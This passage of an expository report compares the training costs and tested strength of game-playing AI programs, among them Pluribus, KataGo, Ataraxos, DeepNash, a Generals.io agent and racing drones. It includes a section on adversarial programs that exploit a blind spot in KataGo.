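Brown and Sandholm illustrated this with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player picks a point on a ring and tries to be as far as possible from the others. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many equilibria. If three players each work out a different even spacing and take their own place in it, they will probably end up unevenly spaced. Their combined choices are then not an equilibrium, even though each player followed an equilibrium strategy, because some of them could have done better by choosing a different point.

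The pair therefore gave up equilibrium as the goal and set out to build a program that beat professionals in practice. They also made the search about four times faster by assuming that opponents had played earlier in the hand as Pluribus would have, a shortcut that has no guarantee even with two players. Michael Wellman, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan who had no part in the project, told Scientific American in *Humans Fold* that it had not been clear whether the two-player techniques would be enough to reach the highest professional level.

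Researchers could calculate the most that any opponent would win against Cepheus, the limit hold'em program. Nobody has such a figure for Pluribus, so the claim that it is superhuman depends entirely on its match results.

### The matches

In the main test, five professionals sat at the table with one copy of Pluribus. They came from a pool of 13 who had each won more than $1 million at poker, including all four of Libratus's opponents. The test ran for 10,000 hands over 12 days, and the professionals shared $50,000, receiving between 40 cents and $1.60 a hand depending on their results.

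Pluribus won 48 mbb per hand, with a standard error of 25. The standard error is the typical size of the error due to chance, and a 95 percent margin is about twice that, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about −1 to 97. Brown and Sandholm tested only whether Pluribus was winning, not whether it was losing. A program that only broke even would do this well 2.8 percent of the time. That passes the usual 5 percent threshold, but a test that allowed for either outcome would give 5.6 percent and narrowly miss it.

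The players also completed 13 hands beyond the planned 10,000. Brown and Sandholm left these out, but including them would have raised the average from 47.7 to 50.9. Facebook AI gave the probability as 2.1 percent instead of 2.8, and 2.1 is about what the higher average would produce.

Even this much precision required a correction for luck, called AIVAT, as in DeepStack's matches. AIVAT subtracts the effect of the cards and averages over the actions Pluribus might have picked. Its estimates can be wrong, but they don't systematically favour either side. The correction reduced the variance by a factor of about nine. Without it, the standard error would have been three times as large, about 75, and the match would have shown almost nothing.

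In the second test, one professional played against five copies of Pluribus. The copies had no information about who their opponents were and did not adapt to them, so they could not deliberately work together. Chris Ferguson and Darren Elias each received $2,000 for playing, and whoever did better got another $2,000. Linus Loeliger finished his hands after Brown and Sandholm submitted their paper.

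| Professional | Hands | Result, mbb per hand | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darren Elias | 5,000 | −40 | 22 |
| Chris Ferguson | 5,000 | −25 | 20 |
| Linus Loeliger | 5,000 | −5 | 10 |

Pluribus beat Elias and Ferguson by an average of 32 mbb per hand, with a standard error of 15. A program that broke even in the long run would do at least that well 1.4 percent of the time. Loeliger, whom many players considered the best in the world at six-player no-limit cash games, also lost to Pluribus. His loss was half its standard error, so he may have been slightly worse than Pluribus, equal to it or slightly better.

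The two tests together are good evidence that Pluribus could beat a table of elite professionals, but they don't establish that it was stronger than the best of them, which is what superhuman means here. The evidence for Libratus is better because it played 120,000 hands and beat every opponent. Pluribus was hundreds of times cheaper to train, but researchers have tested its strength much less thoroughly.

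### What the $144 leaves out

Facebook AI called Pluribus "powerful evidence" that new approaches with modest resources can drive cutting-edge research. It contrasted this with the worry that large teams with millions of dollars would dominate the field. But the $144 covers only the final training run. The professionals in the two published tests together received $56,000, about 390 times that amount. One researcher's pay for a year, assumed to be $200,000, would be nearly 1,400 times the $144.

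Brown and Sandholm also trained earlier versions of Pluribus, and they chose the bet sizes by hand, based on which ones those versions had used often. They have not said how many versions there were. Eleven people played against the program in early testing, and another person built the interface. Pluribus learned its strategy without human games, but its developers had expert help in finding its faults. Elias told a reporter that he had played four tables at a time and alerted the researchers when the program made mistakes, according to Smithsonian Magazine.

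The largest omission is probably inherited work. Brown and Sandholm disclosed in their statement of competing interests that most of Pluribus was older code from Sandholm's laboratory, which had been working on strategic reasoning for 16 years. PSC wrote that they "essentially started over" after Libratus, which may be true of the approach but isn't true of the software. Public money also continued to pay for much of the work, through the National Science Foundation, the Army Research Office and free time on Bridges.

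The claim that superhuman poker costs $144 is therefore wrong about the project as a whole, though more accurate about the computing. Even 100 full-length trial runs would have cost only $14,400 at the same rate, so including the experiments would probably not make Pluribus expensive. A newcomer with $144 would mainly have lacked the code and the experience of two people who had spent years on the problem.

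### Later poker programs

After Pluribus, Brown told Scientific American that he and his colleagues would "close the books on poker". His next program, ReBeL, used poker to test a more general method, which was meant to need much less knowledge of the game. Pluribus had relied on such knowledge to group hands and choose bet sizes, and Brown noted that researchers had written several papers just on how to simplify poker in this way.

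ReBeL treats poker as if the players announced in advance how they would act with every possible hand. Everyone could then calculate the same probabilities for each player's cards. Those probabilities serve as the position, and a neural network learns what each position is worth. In self-play, the program solves a small part of the game at every move and uses the final result to train the network.

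DeepStack had also estimated values from probabilities of this kind. Brown, Sandholm and Amos had criticised that approach for requiring a lot of computation, and ReBeL required a lot too, using hundreds of graphics processors to generate its training data. In 2020, Brown and three Facebook colleagues reported that ReBeL had beaten Dong Kim, one of Libratus's opponents, at two-player no-limit hold'em.

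More recent research has returned to the problem of exploiting an opponent's weaknesses, which Libratus and Pluribus avoided. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) studies this problem in games too large for a program to store a complete strategy. It builds on methods that re-solve the game during play and stop the search early.

The poker programs did not get steadily cheaper. Pluribus was cheap partly because its designers built in what they knew about poker, and ReBeL used far more computing to do without much of that knowledge. This fits Sutton's view that built-in knowledge helps in the short term. However, ReBeL's victory over Kim doesn't show that the extra computing made it a stronger player than Libratus.

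## Ablation experiment: KataGo's efficiency gains in Go

Brown and Sandholm could only guess how much each change in Pluribus had saved. David Wu, who works at the trading firm Jane Street, measured this for KataGo, a Go program he began as a personal project. The final version of *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) reports that KataGo overtook a superhuman program from Facebook with about one-fiftieth of the training compute. To find out why, Wu ran ablations, retraining KataGo without one of his techniques and measuring how much more slowly it learned.

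In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the 361 points of a 19-by-19 grid. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins, after White receives usually 7.5 points to make up for moving second.

### The AlphaZero training loop

KataGo takes its basic design from AlphaZero, which DeepMind described in 2017, after its AlphaGo programs had beaten the best human players. AlphaZero starts from random play and uses no human games. Its neural network looks at a position and produces a policy, which gives a probability for each legal move, and a value, which estimates who will win. Training repeats four steps:

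1. **Search.** The program runs several hundred playouts from the current position. Each playout follows moves the search has already examined until it reaches a new position. The network evaluates that position, and the program updates the average value of every move along the way.
2. **Play.** The program chooses a move that received many playouts, then does the same for the other side until the game ends.
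3. **Record.** For each position, it stores the share of playouts each move received and the eventual winner.
4. **Train.** It adjusts the network so that the policy moves closer to those shares and the value closer to the actual result. The new network then plays the next games.

The search is called Monte Carlo tree search because older programs evaluated positions by playing random games to the end. AlphaZero uses only the network for this. In each position, a playout follows the move c with the highest score on this formula:

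V(c) + k × P(c) × √N / (1 + N(c))

V(c) is the move's average value so far, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. P(c) is the probability the network gave it, N(c) is the number of playouts it has received, and N is the total for all moves. The constant k, which is 1.1 in KataGo, controls how much the search explores. The second part of the formula favours moves that the network likes but the search has hardly examined. In this invented example, the search has run 100 playouts:

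| Move | Average value V | Network's probability P | Playouts so far | Second part of the formula | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 50% | 80 | 0.068 | 0.268 |
| B | 0.10 | 30% | 16 | 0.194 | 0.294 |
| C | −0.20 | 20% | 4 | 0.440 | 0.240 |

The next playout goes to B, although A has the better average. If the search stopped here, the network would learn to give the three moves 80, 16 and 4 percent instead of 50, 30 and 20. Later searches of similar positions would then start from a better first guess.

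Training reduces a quantity called the loss. In KataGo, its main part for each position is

−1.5 × log v − Σ π(m) × log p(m), summed over the legal moves m

where v is the chance the network gave to the result that actually occurred, π(m) is the move's share of the playouts and p(m) is the network's probability for it. The two parts receive very different amounts of information. A game of 200 moves provides 200 sets of move probabilities but only one result, and one bad move late in the game can reverse it. AlphaZero made up for this by playing an enormous number of games.

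### What Wu changed

Wu's first technique, playout cap randomization, deals with this imbalance. KataGo needs many games to learn the value, but it also needs thorough searches to learn the policy, because a short search rarely departs from the network's first guess. Early in training, it searches with 600 playouts on a random quarter of its turns and only about 100 on the rest, and it trains only on positions from the full searches. Two-thirds of the playouts still go into full searches, but the average falls from 600 playouts a move to 225, so the same computing produces about 2.7 times as many games.

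The next technique makes exploration more useful. AlphaZero adds random noise to the policy so that the search occasionally tries moves the network rates as unlikely. But a good move can look bad until the search has followed it for several turns, which takes more than one or two playouts. So once the search has tried a move, KataGo spends at least √(2 × P(c) × N) playouts on it. For a move with a probability P(c) of 2 percent in a search of N = 600 playouts, the minimum is about five. Most of these moves are bad, and the network would learn to play them if the extra playouts stayed in its training data. KataGo therefore removes the playouts that the search would not have chosen by itself, a step called policy target pruning.

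Each layer of AlphaZero's network combines information from neighbouring points, so information takes many layers to get from one corner to the opposite one. But Go often requires a view of the whole board. In a ko, for example, a player can't immediately recapture a stone and usually makes a threat elsewhere first. Wu therefore added global pooling layers, which calculate the average and maximum of each signal across the board and send them to every point.

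KataGo's network also learns to predict the opponent's reply. This lets the network learn more from each recorded game and slightly improves its other parts, though the program never uses the prediction to choose a move.

Wu also trained the network to predict the final score and the final owner of every point. Suppose KataGo loses because it misjudged a group of stones as safe and the opponent captured it. AlphaZero's network would learn only that the game was lost, and would need many similar games to link the loss to that group. KataGo's network gets a correction for each of the board's 361 points, including one for each captured stone. Schraudolph, Dayan and Sejnowski had used the same idea on a small board in the 1990s.

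Finally, Wu gave the network some facts about Go that AlphaZero had to learn from the board alone. These include which groups have three or fewer empty points beside them, which groups cannot escape capture, and which areas are safe whatever the opponent does. KataGo also stops a game once every area is settled. None of this shows which moves are good, but it means the network doesn't have to learn routine calculations.

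### About one-fiftieth of the computing

Facebook built ELF OpenGo, the program KataGo overtook, as an open reproduction of AlphaZero. ELF won all 20 of its games against four professionals ranked in the world's top 30, according to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2022). A program only as strong as its opponents would have had about a one-in-a-million chance of doing that.

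| Program | Chips used | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 5,000 TPUs | 41 TPU-years |
| ELF OpenGo | About 2,000 GPUs | 74 GPU-years |
| KataGo, second run | Up to 28 GPUs for 19 days | 1.4 GPU-years |

ELF used about 53 times as much GPU time as KataGo. At two dollars per GPU-hour, ELF would cost about $1.3 million and KataGo about $24,500. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* puts KataGo's network at the end of this run at around ELF's full strength, and KataGo's history of its runs puts it slightly higher.

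This comparison is fairly sound because both projects used the same model of GPU, Nvidia's V100, and Facebook released its network, so the programs could play each other. The comparison with AlphaZero is much weaker. Its 41 TPU-years can't be converted into GPU-years by a single factor, because a TPU, Google's own chip for neural networks, differs from a V100 in speed, memory and the kind of arithmetic it does best. DeepMind also never released AlphaZero for outsiders to test.

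Even on identical chips, GPU time depends partly on how efficiently the software uses them. To compare KataGo with Leela Zero, a volunteer project that also reproduced AlphaZero, Wu therefore counted each program's network evaluations during self-play. He weighted each evaluation by the network's size, assuming that the computation required was proportional to b × c², where b is the number of blocks of layers and c is the number of signals at each point of the board. An evaluation by KataGo's smallest network, which has 6 blocks and 96 signals, counts as about 1/24 of an evaluation by his reference network, which has 20 blocks and 256 signals.

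Wu's first version of the paper, in February 2019, used this measure and made a more modest claim. Jane Street's *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, his announcement on the firm's blog, gave a saving of about five times over Leela Zero at professional strength and almost a hundred times earlier in training. The table compares versions of roughly equal strength:

| Approximate strength | Leela Zero, billions of evaluations | KataGo, billions of evaluations | Ratio |
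|---|---|---|---|
| Strong club player | 46 | 0.56 | 82 |
| Top amateur | 85 | 2.5 | 34 |
| Strong professional | 157 | 30 | 5 |

KataGo's advantage was shrinking as it got stronger, and Wu warned that some techniques might need changing in a longer run. A reader in February 2019 could reasonably have suspected that he had made only the easy part of training more efficient.

The second run, in May and June 2019, largely resolved that doubt. With much better training settings and some further improvements, it passed the first run's strength in three and a half days, half the time the first run took, and on fewer GPUs. It then went on to reach ELF's level. The factor of 5 compares network evaluations with Leela Zero's, while the factor of about 50 compares GPU time with ELF's, so the difference doesn't mean that KataGo became ten times more efficient between the two reports.

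### What each technique contributed

In the ablations, Wu removed one technique at a time and estimated how much more training KataGo needed to reach the same strength.

| Technique removed | Specific to Go or similar games? | Training needed, relative to the full program |
|---|---|---|
| Playout cap randomization | No | 1.37 |
| Forced playouts and policy target pruning | No | 1.25 |
| Global pooling | No | 1.60 |
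| Predicting the opponent's reply | No | 1.30 |
| Predicting ownership and score | Yes | 1.65 |
| Go-specific inputs and shortcuts | Yes | 1.55 |

The six factors multiply to 9.1. The four general techniques contribute a factor of about 3.6 and the two Go-specific ones a factor of about 2.6. No single technique doubled the program's efficiency, so KataGo's advantage came from many moderate improvements, which a larger team could also have made.

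The multiplication assumes that each technique saves the same proportion whether or not the others are present. Two techniques that solve the same problem would break this assumption. For instance, predicting the opponent's reply and predicting ownership both get more information from a game, so either might help more without the other.

Dividing 53 by 9.1 leaves a factor between five and six, more than the four general techniques contribute combined. Wu thought 9.1 was probably too low, because the ablation runs were shorter than the main run and several techniques became more useful as training went on. He attributed some of the rest to differences in infrastructure and implementation. He couldn't check this by repeating ELF's or AlphaZero's training, which would have taken thousands of chips.

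The order in which KataGo trained its networks may also have contributed to its efficiency. It began with the smallest network and switched to a larger one each time the larger one predicted better, so its early games took very little compute. Leela Zero had also done this, and the technique isn't among the six in the table.

The ablations support part of Sutton's argument and complicate another. AlphaZero had already shown that a program with enough computing power doesn't need to be given facts about Go. But those facts, along with the ownership and score targets, reduced the computation needed for training by a factor of about 2.6 at the level Wu tested. For someone with 28 GPUs, that reduction could determine whether the project was possible.

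### What KataGo inherited

Before Wu started, DeepMind had shown that self-play could produce a superhuman Go program and had published the method. KataGo was therefore a replication, and its low cost doesn't show that one person could have discovered the method first.

Wu also had help with details that the AlphaZero papers left unclear, such as what value the search should give an untried move, which a DeepMind researcher explained on a computer-chess forum. The open-source MiniGo project had worked out other basic details. Leela Zero provided a long series of networks to test against. Wu took the idea of predicting ownership and score from CGI, a program that had learned from existing games, and the idea of predicting the opponent's reply from Darkforest, an earlier Facebook program. He had tested some of his own ideas, including global pooling, on professional games, although KataGo itself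 learned only from self-play.

Jane Street supported some of the early training runs and the experiments needed to prepare them. The $24,500 estimate covers only the second run, not the first run, the ablations, the smaller tests or Wu's own time. Even several times that amount would be far below ELF's $1.3 million.

Facebook's team also had less reason to change the method, because it wanted to reproduce AlphaZero and publish the result. The factor of about 50 therefore doesn't measure how efficient a large team could have been if it had tried to reduce computation.

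### From 28 GPUs to more than 1,500 volunteers

KataGo's later gains relied more on computing power. The third run, from December 2019 to June 2020, took 157 days of training, on 28 GPUs at first and 46 for most of the run. It used about 18 GPU-years, 13 times as much as the second run. Its best network was about 1,000 Elo stronger than the second run's when both searched the same number of positions per move. KataGo's developers caution that Elo differences this large may not accurately predict actual scores.

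The rating of KataGo's strongest type of network hardly moved between day 117 and day 145 of training. The developers then twice reduced the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the network, and the rating rose by about 230 points in less than two weeks. A smaller learning rate usually helps most after long training at a higher one, so the gain probably depended on both the earlier training and the lower rate.

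Volunteers have supplied KataGo's computing power since November 2020. By autumn 2026, 1,520 people had contributed 106 million training games, according to the project's training site, and the most active of them had produced about a tenth of the total. In August 2026 the project began moving self-play to transformers, the type of network behind large language models. The developers describe their transformers as stronger and more efficient than their earlier networks.

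Wang and colleagues estimate that training the strongest KataGo network of 2022 took more than 15,000 GPU-days. That is about 29 times as much as the second run and more than half of what ELF used. Today's KataGo is therefore no longer a low-compute result, even though no company had to pay for all of it.

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked player, played KataGo in a three-game match. He started each game with two extra stones on the board, worth about 18 points, though some analysts had thought he might need as many as six stones. He said beforehand that "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game" (Son, *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*). Shin lost the first game, won the second by 4.5 points and won the third by 11.5 (The Korea Times, *Humans strike back*, 2026).

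According to *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a report in the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报, KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during Shin's turns, while Shin had five hours a game. They played only three games, and Shin said he wasn't confident that he could win consistently with a two-stone handicap. The match suggests that the gap between KataGo and the best human player is smaller than some people had assumed, at least when KataGo has 20 seconds a move, but Shin still needed the handicap to compete.

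### The blind spot

Wang and colleagues found a way to beat KataGo without any handicap. They used a version of the AlphaZero loop to train a second program, called an adversary. The adversary played only against a fixed copy of KataGo, not against itself, and learned from its own moves in those games. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The adversary began with random play and would have lost every game to the full program, so the researchers started it against early published versions of KataGo and moved it on to stronger ones as it improved.

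Their first adversary exploited the rules used in computer Go by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while stray stones in KataGo's territory still counted against it. After only 20.4 GPU-days of training, it won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo playing without search. These wins were partly a technicality, so the researchers prevented KataGo from passing early and trained again.

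The second adversary found a real weakness in KataGo's judgment. It lets KataGo surround a small group with a closed ring of stones, then surrounds that ring from outside. KataGo does not recognise the danger until it can no longer save the ring, and loses a large part of the board in one capture. The adversary won more than 97 percent of games when KataGo searched enough to be superhuman, and 72 percent when KataGo examined ten million positions per move.

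Yet the adversary is a poor Go player that loses even to amateurs. Training it took up to 14 percent of the compute used to train KataGo, or almost six GPU-years, about four times as much as Wu's second run. But human experts learned to use its strategy without a computer and consistently beat several superhuman programs.

KataGo's developers tried to fix the problem by adding positions of this kind to the training data. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that an adversary retrained against the updated December 2023 version won 65 percent of games. The developers added more examples in February 2024. Another adversary, which built larger and longer rings, still won 56 percent of games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo used 65,536 playouts a move. The extra training probably helped, since the attacks became less successful, but it didn't remove the weakness.

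These results mean that KataGo is superhuman at ordinary Go, as Shin accepted, but not reliably stronger than a human who knows where to look for its mistakes. Matches against champions had not shown this because champions normally try to play well, and the winning strategy involves playing badly. Unlike Cepheus, KataGo has no proven limit on its losses, so its worst case may be worse than the one an adversary found.

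The weakness doesn't seem to result from Wu's efficiency gains, because the same attack worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training. Wang and colleagues also reported that Timbers and colleagues trained an opponent against a privately built copy of AlphaZero. The opponent won 65 percent of games when the copy used 800 playouts a move, a setting at which the copy probably ranked among the top 200 professionals or higher.

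## Head-to-head comparison: small teams in Stratego and other recent contests

KataGo reached a level that DeepMind's programs had already reached, but in the board game Stratego, DeepMind's program, DeepNash, had fallen short of the best human players. Six researchers at four American universities then built Ataraxos, which beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated player in the game's history, with 15 wins, 1 loss and 4 draws. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) put the cost of training Ataraxos at under $8,000 and estimated that training DeepNash would have cost between $3 million and $4.5 million.

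Stratego is a little like chess with hidden pieces. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on one side of a ten-by-ten board, and the players then take turns moving one piece. When a piece moves onto an enemy piece, both players reveal their pieces and the higher rank usually captures the lower. A player wins by capturing the enemy flag or leaving the opponent with no legal move.

The poker methods fail in Stratego because no computer can list every arrangement an opponent might be hiding. DeepStack could list all 1,326 hands a poker opponent might hold, but a Stratego player can arrange the pieces in more than 10^33 ways.

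### DeepNash

*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) introduced DeepNash, which plays without search. The paper has 34 authors, including Vincent de Boer, a three-time Stratego world champion who helped find weaknesses in successive versions of the system.

Programs that learn by self-play often cycle through strategies without settling on one. In rock-paper-scissors, a program may favour rock, learn to answer with paper, then scissors, then rock again. To address this, DeepNash's training adds a penalty for choosing an action more often than a fixed reference strategy does, and a matching bonus when the opponent does so. Perolat and colleagues proved that, in simple games, learning then settles on one strategy. That strategy becomes the new reference, and repeating the process leads to a Nash equilibrium.

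In April 2022, DeepNash played 50 ranked games on Gravon, an online games site, and won 42. This put it third in the site's rankings for that year and for all time. Perolat and colleagues claimed only that DeepNash had reached human expert level.

DeepNash's results on Gravon may overstate its strength. Sokota and colleagues pointed out that most players had left Gravon by then, and that the site's final ranking for 2022 lists only 25. DeepNash's opponents also didn't know they were playing a program, so they had no reason to look for weaknesses that a program might repeat. Sokota and colleagues were rivals, but a later test supports their criticism. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, but most of the highest-ranked players who faced it beat it, including Niemeijer.

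### How Ataraxos learns

Ataraxos also learns from self-play without human games. One neural network arranges the pieces and another chooses the moves. After each batch of games, the program raises the probability of moves that turned out better than the network predicted and lowers the probability of those that turned out worse.

Ataraxos pulls its strategy towards random play, a form of regularization, to stop the learning from going in circles. A strong pull keeps learning stable but makes the program play too randomly to play well. With a weak pull and large updates, the strategy can start to circle again. Sokota and colleagues therefore reduced both the pull and the size of the updates as training progressed. Over roughly 42,000 rounds, their settings reduced the pull on the move network by a factor of about 24 and the network's learning rate by a factor of 20.

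When they weakened the pull too quickly, the program improved fast at first but became predictable, which left it little room to learn and often made it easy to exploit. The program never became strong when they weakened the pull too slowly.

Sokota and colleagues also trained the move network on at most a quarter of the moves played, choosing those whose results differed most from the predictions. This made each round about 2.5 times faster. The program also learned more from each game and ended up stronger, though they could not fully explain why.

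### Search as one more learning step

Perolat and colleagues had considered search in Stratego intractable. Ataraxos makes it manageable by guessing the hidden pieces instead of considering every arrangement. A third network, the belief network, learns to make these guesses from self-play games, where the program can check the right answer. Before each move in a real game, Ataraxos does the following:

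1. It draws possible sets of enemy pieces from the belief network, with likelier ones coming up more often.
2. It tries each legal move against these guesses and plays on until 40 moves have been made in all, using the move network for both sides. It does this about 1,000 times in total.
3. It averages the move network's estimates of the final positions to get a value q for each legal move, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win.
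4. It updates its strategy for this one decision, much as it would in training, and picks a move at random from the new probabilities.

The new probability of a move m is proportional to

[e^q(m) × r(m)^α × p(m)^β]^(1/(α+β))

where p(m) is the probability from the move network and r(m) is the probability under random play. The constants α = 0.002 and β = 0.02 set how strongly the result stays close to each. In this invented example, random play would choose the three moves equally often:

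| Move | Move network's probability | Estimated value q | Probability after search |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.10 | 32% |
| B | 30% | 0.13 | 67% |
| C | 10% | 0.05 | 1% |

Move B becomes the most likely choice because it looks slightly better, but the program still plays A about a third of the time. Always choosing the highest-value move would give away information about the hidden pieces.

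The search raised Ataraxos's rating from 2,095 to 2,218 Elo and takes about 1.26 seconds a move on one H100, a data-centre graphics processor. When Sokota and colleagues replaced the belief network's guesses with ones that assumed a random opponent, the rating fell to 2,148, although the margins of error overlap slightly. Removing the pull towards the move network lowered the rating to 1,733, far below the 2,095 achieved without search, because the search learned to beat the move network's style of play, which other opponents don't share.

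### The match with Niemeijer

Niemeijer has won four world championships and 15 Dutch titles, and has been ranked first for more than 600 weeks. He played 20 games against Ataraxos on the website Strategus over three weeks, which gave him time to rest and prepare. He knew the program would not adapt to him. He received $1,000 for taking part, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw, for a total of $1,300.

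An equal opponent would win at least 15 of 16 decisive games only about 0.03 percent of the time. That calculation treats the games as independent. They were not, because Niemeijer could change his tactics, but that should have helped him. At the world championship in August 2025, Ataraxos also won 38 of 40 demonstration games against attendees.

This match is much better evidence than DeepNash's games on Gravon, since the best player had money at stake and time to look for weaknesses. It is still only one serious match against one person, and it doesn't rule out a blind spot like KataGo's. Stratego also has far fewer serious players than chess or Go, so its champions have faced less competition.

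Like TD-Gammon, Ataraxos plays in ways that experts had avoided. It often puts its flag in a back corner, which people consider hard to defend, and surrounds the flag with bombs only about two-thirds of the time. It also makes some bluffs that strong players think are too risky.

### Who estimated the costs

Sokota and colleagues trained Ataraxos's setup and move networks on 16 H100s for a week and its belief network on four H100s for four days. That is 3,072 GPU-hours, or about $6,100 at $2 per GPU-hour. They put the cost at under $8,000, using a cloud company's 2025 prices.

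Sokota and colleagues also estimated DeepNash's training cost, using Google's 2025 prices. DeepNash's developers had reported using 1,024 TPU nodes, and one of its lead authors recalled that training had taken two to three months on Google's third-generation chips. The estimate therefore depends partly on his memory, and it isn't what DeepMind paid. But even if training had taken half as long as he remembered, it would still have cost nearly 200 times as much as training Ataraxos.

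Comparing the amount of training avoids the problem of prices:

| | DeepNash | Ataraxos |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play games | 5.5 billion | 160 million |
| Training examples | 5 to 10 trillion | 50 billion |
| Estimated cost | $3 million to $4.5 million | Under $8,000 |

Ataraxos needed about 1/34 as many games as DeepNash and between 1/100 and 1/200 as many examples. It was also stronger, judging by the two programs' results against people. They never played each other, because DeepMind told Sokota and colleagues that DeepNash's code no longer worked.

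As with Pluribus, the low figure covers only the final run. New York University supplied the computing, and the U.S. Office of Naval Research and the National Science Foundation helped fund the project.

### The same methods in other games

Sokota and colleagues also tried their method on three other games, because a method tuned to one game might work only in that game. The GPU-hours for Hanabi are not directly comparable with the rest because the chips differ.

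| Game | Training compute | Opponents or comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Barrage Stratego | 1,200 H100-hours | Three of the four top-ranked people |
| Hanabi | 72 L40-hours for each version | Earlier programs' scores |
| Dou dizhu | 224 H100-hours | Two earlier programs |

Barrage is a faster form of Stratego with eight pieces a side. Without search, the program beat Axel Hangg by 29 wins to 17, Sébastien Crot by 36 to 12 and Niemeijer by 26 to 21, with a few draws in each 50-game series. The narrow win over Niemeijer could easily have been luck. The program played him again with search and won by 31 to 14. Together, the four results are strong evidence that the program was better than these three players.

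In Hanabi, players cooperate to play cards in the right order, but each can see everyone's cards except their own. With two players, the new program averaged 24.65 points out of 25 and played a perfect game 78 percent of the time. It beat the previous record using about a hundredth as much computation. It also set records with three, four and five players.

Dou dizhu is a Chinese card game in which two players team up against a third. The new program beat PerfectDou, the strongest earlier program, by about 0.2 points a game, with a standard error of 0.015.

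The Hanabi and dou dizhu results are records among programs and don't show that either program is superhuman. Stratego shows how little such contests can reveal about play against people. Ataraxos won 97 to 99 of 100 games against each of five older programs, and DeepNash had won about 98 percent or more against the same five, but only DeepNash lost to leading human players.

The same caution applies to Athénan, a program by Quentin Cohen-Solal and Tristan Cazenave of Paris Dauphine University that learns many board games through self-play. It won medals at the 2025 Computer Olympiad, but its opponents there were other programs.

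### Generals.io

*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) applied similar ideas to a fast online strategy game. Two players each start with one base, called a general, on a map of up to 23 by 23 squares. They build armies, take territory and try to capture the other's general. Each player sees only the squares near their territory, and both move at the same time, twice a second.

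Matej Straka had built an earlier program for his master's thesis. In *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning*, Straka (2026) wrote that a slow simulator had forced him to take shortcuts. When the program started training by playing at random, it almost never captured a general, so it had little to learn from. He therefore trained it first to imitate 16,320 human games, then gave it extra rewards for gaining land and armies. It reached the top 25 but won only about a tenth of its games against the best human players.

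For the second program, Straka and colleagues rewrote the simulator to run entirely on graphics processors and dropped both shortcuts. The program started from random play and received a reward only for winning. To help it at first, they placed the two generals close together, then moved them apart as it improved. The final run took seven days on four H200 processors, or 672 GPU-hours, which would cost about $1,350 at $2 per GPU-hour. All the experiments in the paper took 3,550 GPU-hours, more than five times as much, not counting earlier development.

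From April to June 2026, the program played on the game's public ladder and finished first in all ten weekly standings. It won 946 of 1,147 rated games. Against Mithraaaa, whom the community regards as the best player ever, its record by September was 189 wins and 67 losses. Against shimatetsu, the other top-rated player, it was 32 wins and 18 losses. An equally strong player would do that well against shimatetsu about 3 percent of the time, so that record is weaker evidence that the program is the better player.

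The ladder had 14,616 players during the two months, but only 571 played at least 100 games. The game also has no professional circuit like those in poker or Go, so its best players are weaker evidence of the limits of human ability than a Go champion is. The players knew they were playing a program, but nobody paid them to find its weaknesses. They had half a second for each move, while the program needed about 0.03 seconds on a laptop, so some of its advantage may come from speed.

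Ratings recalculated from every ranked game put the program first, though the margin depends on how quickly old games lose their influence. The chance that another player was at least as good was 0.3 percent when ratings reflected roughly the last 40 games, and 25 percent when they reflected only the last ten. The program was probably better than anyone on the ladder, but its lead over the best human players was smaller than Ataraxos's lead over Niemeijer.

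Straka and colleagues tested three parts of their method:

- **Averaging.** In matches, the program uses a running average of the network's weights from roughly the last thousand rounds of training. This version was 32 Elo stronger than the latest weights at the end of the run, at almost no cost.
- **Filtering.** The program trains on a selected quarter of its moves, as Ataraxos does. In 24-hour tests, runs that discarded some moves ended 150 to 250 Elo above runs that kept them all. They learned about equally fast per game, so the gain came from completing more rounds in the same time.
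- **Extra rewards.** Rewards for land and armies gave the program a lead of about 150 Elo after 24 hours on one processor. The lead fell to about 90 after 48 hours.

The last result fits Sutton's argument that built-in knowledge helps most when computing is scarce. Straka and colleagues suspect that the advantage would shrink further in a full-length run, but they did not test this. In an earlier experiment that Straka described, the extra rewards seemed to slow learning, so the effect may depend on details of the set-up.

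### Drone racing

Two university groups have also beaten champion pilots in drone racing, a physical sport. The pilots wear video goggles and steer small aircraft through a course of gates at high speed.

Swift, a drone built at the University of Zurich with researchers from Intel, raced three champion pilots in a study published in *Nature* in 2023. The pilots had a week to practise on the course. Swift won 15 of 25 races: five of nine against Alex Vanover, four of seven against Thomas Bitmatta and six of nine against Marvin Schaepper. A drone evenly matched with the pilots would win at least 15 of 25 races about 21 percent of the time, so the total is weak evidence by itself. Swift also recorded the fastest time, about half a second ahead of the best human, which is better evidence.

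Swift's control network trained in simulation for about 50 minutes on a desktop computer with one graphics card. A simulator never matches real air, motors and cameras exactly, so the researchers corrected it using real flights in a hall where a motion-capture system with many cameras tracked the drone precisely. During the races, Swift relied on its own camera, motion sensors and computer.

In April 2025, a drone from Delft University of Technology won a knockout tournament against human pilots in Abu Dhabi, beating three former champions of the Drone Champions League. It carried a single forward-facing camera and raced on an organiser's course rather than in the team's own laboratory. This was a more demanding test than Swift's, although a few knockout races are a small sample.

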